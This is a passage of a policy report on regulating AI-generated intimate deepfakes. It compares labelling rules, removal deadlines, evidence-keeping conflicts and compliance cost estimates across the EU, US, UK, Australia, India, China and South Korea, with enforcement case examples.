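| Creation | Training datasets, models, apps and websites that run them | Good over a company that runs a service; almost none over a model people have already downloaded |
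| Distribution | Social networks, deepfake sites, messaging | Depends on who the operator is and where |
| Discovery | Creation communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores | Good for the United States, where the largest search, advertising and app-store companies are based |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, hosting, domain names, sign-on services | Good over large suppliers, but a site can change supplier |
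| Payment | Card networks, payment services, cryptocurrency | Good over cards, poor over cryptocurrency |

The United States has more power over the deepfake pornography business than any other country, but has used little of it in legislation. In nonbinding letters in 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked search engines to steer users away from such material, and asked card and payment companies to refuse sellers. Search engines had made deepfake pornography sites easy to find. In 2023, the researcher Genevieve Oh ran 6,000 searches combining the names of 100 public figures with the word "deepfake", and 99.69% returned such a site on the first page.

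Companies can sometimes act against deepfakes when no statute requires it. NBC News reported in April 2026 that Apple had threatened to remove Grok from its App Store over sexualised deepfakes. Removal from an app store affects a service in every country at once, unlike a regulator's notice.

Cutting off one supplier does not always stop a site. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency when card processors withdrew in 2025, one of several such cases that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) describes a nudification service that disguised its payments as sales of video-game content on a large online marketplace. The marketplace suspended the sellers after journalists alerted it. The operators could do this without relying on a country with weak financial rules because the marketplace did not check what was being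 sold.

### How hosts hide, and how police find them

Website A is the site most likely to have chosen its jurisdiction for favorable laws. Several versions of it run on infrastructure associated with one small country, under different company names and with changing suppliers, and it offers no way to request removal of content. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could not establish which country's law governs it. However, its owners may have chosen this arrangement to hide themselves, regardless of that country's deepfake laws.

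Website B lists more than 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it will not host. Its administrators have promised to follow the British rules on age checks, but they also encourage users to disguise their location. A host can therefore formally comply with a rule and still serve the people the rule was meant to stop. The British company that withdrew its nudification sites from Australia in 2025 took a more effective step, though only for that country.

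Police have had some success with cross-border cases. On CFAKE, the site seized in June 2026, French investigators identified about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, and some 200,000 user accounts, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). France received the evidence under the Budapest Convention, a treaty South Korea has yet to join. Police arrested the suspect in France, so extradition was unnecessary. No extradition over deepfakes of adults appears to have been reported anywhere.

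A similar operation in October concerned stolen photographs, not AI images. French police arrested two brothers accused of selling intimate pictures of more than 17,000 women and girls, and seized €700,000 in cryptoassets, according to Reuters' *France arrests brothers suspected of running site with nude images* (2026).

Seizing a site's domain achieves less if its owner isn't found. In September 2026 a New York prosecutor seized the domains of 12 sites showing about 1,200 people (Manhattan District Attorney's Office, *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The office said it would watch for the sites reappearing under other names, which suggests it expected some to return. Greig (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* that the prosecutor would not say whether arrests would follow.

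Identifying a suspect can be slow even within one country. Ottawa police took nearly four months to identify a suspect in a case involving dozens of women, according to Unpublished's *How Ottawa police tracked down suspects in AI deepfake investigation* (2026). An Airbnb booking led them to a man in Nova Scotia, who faces 79 charges. Journalists have sometimes been quicker. In 404 Media's *Unmasking Deepfakes Kingpins*, the Bellingcat investigator Kolina Koltai describes finding the man behind two more deepfake sites and seeing sites go offline because of her work.

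### Weaker law, weaker moderation or anonymity?

Activity grew both on sites outside American reach and on American ones, which suggests that people did not move mainly to find weaker law. 4chan had the largest increase in the study, though it gives an American business address and explains how to submit a request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The operators whom police and journalists have found lived in Canada and France, and none is known to have moved there for the law. Anthony Rotondo, who posted on MrDeepFakes, relied on living outside Australia, but there is no sign that he had left for that reason. There is little evidence that hosts choose countries for their law, and almost none that individual offenders do.

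Weaker moderation explains more of the movement. Reddit's ban led to the creation of MrDeepFakes, and Civitai's ban sent models to Hugging Face and probably some users to 4chan, though the law had not changed in the places they left. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, often before a removal request could take effect, and users complain that moderators ignore the site's own rules. Weaker moderation does not explain every case, since Website B removes material on request and also grew. The effects of moderation and law also overlap, because a site may moderate more strictly when it expects a new statute. Civitai changed its policy in April 2025, while Congress was considering the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

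Anonymity explains why so many people did not need to move. In *It Takes a Forum*, unnamed users wrote nearly 96% of the 4chan comments and 93% of those targeting private individuals, so anonymity is the norm there rather than a precaution for the worst posts. A user whom nobody can identify has little reason to compare the laws of two countries. Anonymity matters even more to operators, and in several cases a site went offline around the time its operator was identified. Journalists supplied most of those names and are also the main source for the claim that exposure closed the sites, so the claim needs more independent evidence. Anonymity is still the best explanation for why a man could run the most notorious site of its kind from a suburb of Toronto.

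## One service, many rulebooks: labels, removal deadlines and cost

Sites like MrDeepFakes mostly ignored the law, but a service that tries to obey it has to work out the rules in every country where it has users. Suppose a company in Ireland with 120 employees runs a website where people make images with AI and post them in public galleries. The site has eight million users a month, 800,000 of them in the United Kingdom. Its terms forbid synthetic intimate images, but some users get past its filters.

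Those numbers affect which rules apply. With 120 employees, the company is too large for the DSA's small-business exemptions. California's labelling law applies to image generators with more than a million monthly users. In the United Kingdom, Ofcom recommends that high-risk services with more than 700,000 monthly British users automatically check for known child abuse images, and a website full of user-made pictures is likely to be high-risk.

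### Rules that apply before anyone complains

| Place | Labels and marks | Looking for illegal images |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Machine-readable marks on AI output, and visible labels on deepfakes that professional users publish: 2 August 2026 (2 December for marks from older systems) | No general duty to monitor; safeguards against generating intimate images: 2 December 2026 |
| US, federal | None | No duty to search |
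| US, California | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detection tool: 2 August 2026 | Check uploads for such marks: 1 January 2027 |
| UK | No general duty | Match uploads with known child abuse images: March 2025; with known intimate images: 30 September 2026 |
| Australia | No general duty | Known child abuse images, under industry codes and standards: from December 2023 |
| India | Prominent label and embedded metadata: 20 February 2026 | Technical measures to block illegal AI images: same date |
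| China | Visible label and hidden marks: 1 September 2025 | Check uploads for hidden marks and label suspected AI images: same date |
| South Korea | Notice that the output is AI-generated: 22 January 2026 | Larger services compare uploads with known illegal sexual material: December 2021 |

The labelling rules differ mainly in who must act. Daws (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* that the European duties cover both providers, who supply an AI system, and deployers, who use one. The Irish company is a provider and must embed the marks. Most of its users are private individuals, so the Act does not require them to add a visible label. In India the service itself must make sure the label is there. Raghuvanshi adds in *Rules to regulate AI generated content notified* that it must also stop people from removing the label, though routine editing and academic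 use in good faith are exempt. Services with at least five million registered users in India must ask users to declare AI-made posts and must check those declarations.

Companies had little time to prepare for the Indian rules, which took effect ten days after the ministry notified them on 10 February 2026. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Summary Note* (2026), a law firm's guide, called this "an aggressive timeline". Six months later, a national newspaper article, Singh's *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (2026), still described the rules as proposals. A foreign company without an Indian lawyer could make the same mistake.

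The British rules on detection depend on hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from an image, and a service that holds the hashes of known illegal images can recognise copies without storing the images themselves. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) recommends a database at least as good as StopNCII.org, where victims can create a hash on their own device without uploading the image. A service may use another method if it can show that the method works as well, but it must keep a record of it. Ofcom strengthened its separate measures on child abuse images in November, according to its *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

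Hash matching suits a service that receives copies from elsewhere. It does little about the Irish company's main problem, because a picture its own generator has just made is not in any database. The European duty to build safeguards into the generator is more useful for that problem.

### Two hours, 24 hours or 48 hours

| Place | Deadline for removal | What starts the clock | Reports and records |
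|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Promptly, with no fixed number of hours: February 2024 | A notice with reasons, location, contact details and a statement of good faith | Reasons to the person who posted; reports of suspected threats to life or safety |
| US, federal | 48 hours: 19 May 2026 | A signed request with location, a statement of good faith and contact details | Report child abuse images and keep them for a year |
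| US, California | Hide the image during review and decide within 30 days: January 2025 | A report from the person shown | Confirm receipt within 48 hours |
| UK | 48 hours: enacted April 2026, no start date announced | A report from the person shown or someone acting for them | Record any alternative to Ofcom's measures |
| Australia | Normally 24 hours: January 2022 | A notice from the eSafety Commissioner | As the notice requires |
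| India | Two hours for nudity or impersonation; three hours for official orders: 20 February 2026 | A complaint from the person shown or someone acting for them; a government or court order | Keep removed material for 180 days |
| China | No general number of hours; the service publishes its own limit: January 2023 | A user's complaint or an official order | Keep logs for six months if it supplies unlabelled images on request |
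| South Korea | Without delay: December 2020 | A request from the victim or an official body | Larger services report yearly on removals |

India's removal deadlines are the shortest by far. Until this year, they were 36 hours for official orders and 24 hours for sensitive complaints, according to a minister's statement to parliament reported in IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). A service that misses a deadline can lose its hosting exemption.

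The British deadline is still some way off in practice. In September, Ofcom (2026) promised to consult by the end of the year on the code of practice that will explain it. The California deadline may not survive a challenge, because a court used Section 230 to strike down the state's law on removing election deepfakes.

To serve users in China, a foreign company would probably need a local operator, a registered algorithm and verified user accounts, so many services of this size will not try.

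### Where one policy can satisfy everyone

Most of these rules differ but don't conflict. The company can put a visible label and hidden marks on every image it generates, wherever the user lives. Chinese, Indian and Californian laws require different details in the hidden marks, but one file can hold them all. As a result, artists in countries with no labelling rule get a label they may not want.

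One complaint form can also serve several countries. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* asks for only the four items American law requires. The *Delegated powers memorandum* lists similar elements for a British report, plus a declaration that the complainant is the person shown or acts for them. Neither country requires victims to send an identity document, so a form with the British declarations and an American signature would be valid in both.

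Copies are a little harder to handle because American law covers "known identical copies", while the British duty also covers images that are "substantially the same", such as a cropped version. The company can apply the British standard everywhere.

The same approach works for deadlines, but it is expensive. If the company removed every reported synthetic intimate image within two hours, it would meet every fixed deadline in the table, but it would need someone on duty at all times. Ofcom puts the cost of a content moderator at £20 to £39 an hour, so staffing one post around the clock costs roughly £175,000 to £342,000 a year. Moderators in a country with lower wages would cost less.

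The company could instead promise removal within two hours only for complaints under Indian law, and within 48 hours for American ones. That is legal and cheaper. But if A, from the standard case, lived in Ohio, A would wait up to two days for a removal that a victim in Delhi would get within two hours.

### Duties that do conflict

The rules on keeping evidence and the rules on deleting personal data come closest to a true conflict. American law requires a service that reports child abuse images to preserve them for a year, and India's rules require it to keep removed material for 180 days. Under the GDPR, a person can ask a company to erase data about them. The GDPR makes an exception for data a company must keep by law, but only under EU or member state law, so an American or Indian statute does not qualify by itself.

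For images of children, the company can probably rely on another ground, such as the need to preserve evidence for legal claims, and no European authority is likely to fine it for helping the police. Images of adults are harder to deal with. Suppose an Indian user makes a fake nude of an Irish woman, and she asks the company to destroy every copy. The company can move the picture to an encrypted store that nobody else can open, but that is not what she asked for. If it deletes the picture, it may break the Indian rule. No court or regulator appears to have decided such a case. In practice the risk is small, because the company can delete the file after six months, which meets her request late but complies with the Indian rule.

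Conflicts between speech laws are rarer than they seem. The First Amendment restrains American governments, so a company does not violate it by removing a lawful parody to comply with Indian law. A conflict would require a law that forbids removal. A 2021 Texas law limits the removal of posts because of their viewpoint, but it covers only platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users.

The conflict is usually between governments' rules, and companies handle it by blocking content only in the country that bans it. A parody of a South Korean candidate, for example, can be hidden in South Korea for the 90 days before a vote and stay visible everywhere else. Blocking by country does not satisfy a regulator that demands worldwide removal. In 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner wanted X to hide a video of a stabbing in a Sydney church from all its users. X hid it only in Australia, and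 the Federal Court refused to extend an order requiring X to hide it worldwide. The video was not a deepfake, but a deepfake would raise the same problem. Companies have little reason to resist worldwide removal of synthetic intimate images, since they already ban them everywhere.

Under American law, requiring companies to search for illegal images may conflict with prosecuting the people who upload them. In 2025 the FTC settled a case against Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, over its failure to block child abuse images. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues in *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (Techdirt, 2025) that the settlement endangers prosecutions. Companies usually search their users' files voluntarily, so the constitutional limits on government searches do not apply. If a federal agency orders the search, a defendant can argue that the company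 was acting for the government without a warrant, and a judge may exclude the evidence. The headline presents this as certain, but the article appeared soon after the settlement, before any court could have ruled on the question.

The company can obey such an order without breaking another law, so the problem would fall on prosecutors. British rules on hash matching raise less of a problem, because Ofcom is not an American government body. The conflict between testing a model for abuse images and obeying the laws against producing them is more serious for the Irish company, because it has a model to test.

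### Do short deadlines remove lawful pictures?

Companies usually lose less by deleting too much than by deleting too little. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects services that remove lawful material in good faith. The British duty leaves more room for judgement, because it does not apply if the service considers that the picture is not an intimate image or that the person reporting it is not the subject or their representative. But the penalties still encourage removal. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) notes that failing to comply with a formal Ofcom order to remove such content is a crime.

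Databases of hashes can spread a mistake to many services at once. The *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) from DSIT, the British technology department, reports that about 50 organisations and individuals commented on Ofcom's proposals for intimate images. Some objected that a database may contain unverified hashes, whose original pictures nobody has checked. This is hard to avoid with StopNCII because, to protect privacy, the picture never leaves the victim's device. A malicious user could submit the hash of a lawful photograph, and every participating service might then block it. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) address this by having people review a proportion of the matches.

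Outside checking may work better than leaving a service with two moderators to guess whether a stranger consented. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a duty on ministers to choose a registry, such as the Revenge Porn Helpline, that will give services information about reported images. Ministers can also appoint "trusted flaggers".

India's removal deadlines are the shortest. Singh reports concern that services will rely on automated systems, which may delete parody, satire and political comment, and that users will have little chance to challenge an order before the content is removed. Orders must now give reasons, which helps users challenge them later. These concerns are predictions, and nobody appears to have counted wrongful removals under the Indian rules.

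A 2017 German law gave large social networks 24 hours to remove plainly illegal posts after a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million. Critics expected mass deletion, but in the first half of 2018 YouTube removed about 27% of the posts reported under the law, and Twitter about 11%. Those figures do not show how many removals were mistakes, and the law mostly concerned hate speech. *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024), a review by the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which checks the British government's cost estimates, mentions a study of the German law by the Centre for European Policy Studies that the committee found somewhat reassuring.

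There is firmer evidence that services remove too little. In 2024, University of Michigan researchers posted 50 AI-generated nudes of invented women on X, then used other accounts to report half as copyright infringements and half as nudity shared without consent. X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within about a day and none of the others in three weeks. The copyright reports carried legal consequences for X, whereas the others relied on its own policy. The sample is small and from one platform, but it supports the case for a legal deadline. It also suggests that a platform under legal pressure may comply with reports without checking them closely, as critics of the 48-hour rule fear.

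### What governments think compliance costs

No estimate isolates the cost of deepfake rules. The three below cover wider duties and use different methods.

| Estimate | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | £263 million a year for businesses, in 2019 prices | Assumed actions by 25,100 platforms, priced item by item |
| Australia's duty of care | A$1.408 million a year for businesses, averaged over ten years | Labour and legal costs beyond those of existing law |
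| Ofcom's measure on known child abuse images, for one service | £17,000 to £339,000 to build, then £4,000 to £85,000 a year to maintain | Staff time multiplied by wages |

The British government's impact assessment of the Online Safety Act (2024) puts the total cost over ten years at £2.97 billion, with a range from £2.16 billion to £3.85 billion. Extra content moderation accounts for about two-thirds. Ofcom's fees add £539 million, and courts and prosecutors about £170 million. Understanding the rules costs businesses only £40 million to £74 million, which suggests that studying them is a small part of the burden in any one country, though it might be a larger part for a company serving forty countries.

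The government could not estimate how much harm the Act would prevent, so it calculated how much the Act would have to prevent to cover its costs. Analysts estimated the cost of seven kinds of online harm: child sexual abuse involving physical contact, modern slavery, hate crime, illegal drug sales, cyberstalking, fraud and cyberbullying. For child abuse, they multiplied an annual cost of £5.41 billion by 19%, the share of recorded offences that police had marked as having an online element, to get £1.03 billion a year. The Act breaks even if it reduces the total cost of these harms by 1.3% on average, or between 0.9% and 1.7% across the range of costs.

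This figure depends heavily on uncertain estimates, though it sounds like an easy target. The previous version of the assessment gave 2.1%. According to the RPC, the figure fell because the estimated harm over ten years rose from £135 billion to £254 billion, mostly because analysts now thought cyberstalking was much more common. The police marker also does not show whether an offence would have happened without the internet. On the other hand, the analysts left out many harms, including intimate image abuse except where it forms part of another crime, which lowers the estimate. The assessment therefore supports the Act as a whole fairly well but provides almost no information about whether the deepfake rules are worth their cost. The RPC also wanted the assessment to cover AI-generated content more thoroughly, since older moderation methods such as keyword filters may miss it.

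The most useful estimate for the Irish company is in Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024), which assumes that a software engineer needs two to 18 months to build a system for matching known child abuse images, with equal time from managers, analysts and lawyers. At the top of the range, Ofcom also doubles the median British wage. Eighteen months at £10,051 a month for the engineer and £8,782 for the others comes to about £339,000. Software, hardware and data cost at least £1,000 a year more, and people must also review the matches. Google objected that such broad assumptions cannot produce reliable costs for a particular company. The objection is fair, but Google did not have to publish its own costs, and independent figures from companies are scarce.

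DSIT concedes that there is "a lack of robust quantitative evidence" for intimate images of adults. The Irish company could probably reuse much of a system it had already built for child abuse images, so the measure for intimate images of adults should cost less than the one for child abuse images.

### Why the British figure is hundreds of times the Australian one

A$1.408 million is roughly £700,000, so the British estimate is more than 300 times as high. The United Kingdom has about two and a half times as many people as Australia, so population explains very little of the difference.

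The starting points explain more of the difference. Australia already had an online-safety law with codes and standards, and its estimate counts only the change from "business as usual". The British government compared its Act with a situation where companies had made mostly voluntary promises. According to the Office of Impact Analysis, the Australian figure also covers only Australian businesses, but the largest services are foreign. *Certification as Impact Analysis Equivalent* (Mackay, 2026), a letter from a senior official at the communications department, assigns all of the cost to business and none to community organisations or individuals.

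The two governments also counted different costs. The Australian estimate covers studying the law, setting up internal systems and answering requests for reports. Its published description does not mention extra moderators, the largest item in the British estimate. Officials prepared the Australian estimate before the Senate added the right to sue services in November, so it could not include lawsuits. A few expensive ones could cost more than A$1.408 million.

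The Australian number is probably too low for the law Parliament passed. The Office of Impact Analysis checked only whether the review of the old Act covered the right questions and options, not the quality of the analysis behind the number. The RPC did examine the British method and rated it fit for purpose, but called the result indicative. Neither government has yet published what companies have spent.

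### Who pays, and who leaves

Industry groups want countries to harmonise their rules, and the Australian review of the old Act partly supported this. It predicted that a duty of care would bring Australian law closer to British and European law and so reduce costs for international services. American supporters of federal pre-emption make the same argument about the differing laws of the fifty states. The usual reply is that large companies already run one moderation system worldwide, with local exceptions, so another country's rules cost them little. On this view, small services with few problems bear the burden.

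The British figures qualify both positions. The RPC reports that large and medium-sized businesses should bear about 94% of the cost, which leaves about £16 million a year for small ones. If four in five of the 25,100 platforms are small, each would pay less than £1,000 a year on average, which is unlikely to be ruinous.

Averages hide the small, high-risk services, though. Software costs about as much to write for a few users as for many. If two services each spend £339,000 on the same matching system, the one with 700,000 British users pays about 48 pence per user and the one with seven million pays about five. Small file-sharing services are not exempt from this measure if their risk is high, because Ofcom dropped the minimum number of users it first proposed. That is defensible, because offenders can use the smallest service as easily as the largest.

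In October, Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reported contact with 25 services at high risk of hosting intimate images shared without consent. Several were installing StopNCII's system, several had blocked British users, and Ofcom opened investigations into two pornography providers that it did not name. Industry can cite the withdrawals as proof that the burden is excessive, but Parliament may have meant to target sites that would rather lose British visitors than check for known abuse. Blocking British users also leaves the images online for everyone else, including people abroad who know the woman shown.

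A cycling forum better illustrates the burden on harmless services. In December 2024 the operator of LFGSS, a London forum for cyclists, announced that he would close it because he feared personal liability under the Online Safety Act, which he found hard to interpret. Other people later took it on. The forum had no known problem with abuse images and the likely cost of complying was modest, so an estimate of labour costs would not have predicted his decision.

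Australian officials similarly warned that small or low-risk services may think they must do more than the law requires, and that some may moderate too strictly. They plan to issue clear guidance and may later consider exemptions for very low-risk services. The RPC raises the opposite danger, that harmful content will move to small platforms without the money or the will to comply. Users of deepfake sites have already made such moves when larger services tightened their rules.

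Harmonisation would help most with details that nobody has a strong reason to defend, such as the complaint form, the fields in a hidden mark and the definition of a copy. Governments could agree on those without agreeing about parody or nudity. India has already shown some flexibility by dropping a draft rule that labels must cover 10% of an image and requiring only a "prominent" label. Deadlines are more difficult, since a common limit of 48 hours would be worse for Indian victims, and a limit of two hours would oblige every service in the world to employ night staff or rely on automated removal.
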